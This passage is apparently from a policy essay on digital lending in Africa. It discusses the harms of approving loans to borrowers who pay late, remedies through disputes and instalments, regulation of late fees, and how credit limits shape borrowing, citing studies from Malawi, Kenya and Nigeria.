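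Approval is most likely to harm people who can repay only by borrowing again, or who will pay late without knowing the cost. These borrowers are unlikely to complain, because they got the loan they asked for. The lender may have no reason to object either. In Malawi, total late fees rose with borrowers' credit scores, and the researchers calculated that the lender would have lost money if it had charged only the late fee in its published terms. A lender that scores customers by expected profit could come to prefer people who pay late over people who pay on time.

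A remedy that only turns refusals into approvals would not help these people. If a lender's data showed four unpaid loans when it approved a fifth, the borrower should be able to contest that approval too, and have the late fees cancelled and any resulting listing removed. The remedy could still require the borrower to repay the principal, in instalments, because lenders would otherwise object that borrowers could take the money and then dispute the loan.

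There is evidence that instalments help overdue borrowers repay. In *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues worked with a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa to study customers who were 90 to 150 days overdue. Of those offered four weekly instalments, 25 percent paid something, compared with 16 percent of those who got only weekly reminders. The instalment group was also 41 percent more likely to settle in full. About 80 percent of people who settled took another loan from the lender. Messages promising new credit to anyone who repaid did not increase repayment on average and may have added to borrowers' stress.

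Prices need a different remedy, since the same fee usually applies to every customer. If one Kutchova borrower had disputed the 12.5 percent late fee and won, Airtel could have refunded her and kept charging everyone else. A regulator could order refunds for everyone and require the lender to show the full cost, including late fees, before the customer accepts. The Malawi lesson suggests that better information alone won't reduce borrowing or default, so a regulator worried about either would also have to limit the fees.

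A low limit is the hardest decision to judge. Near the M-Shwari cut-off, customers borrowed up to their limit almost every time, so the limit the lender set largely determined how much they owed. In Nigeria, each extra 1,000 naira in the first offer led people to borrow about 1,240 naira more in total, with no measurable gain in well-being. Turning a refusal into a small loan therefore seems to help borrowers more than turning a small loan into a larger one, at least up to about $36. These results are weak evidence about a trader who needs Sh50,000 for stock. She should be able to show a reviewer her sales book and ask for more. A customer who keeps borrowing to her limit should be able to have it lowered, and the lender's software should not raise it again the next month.
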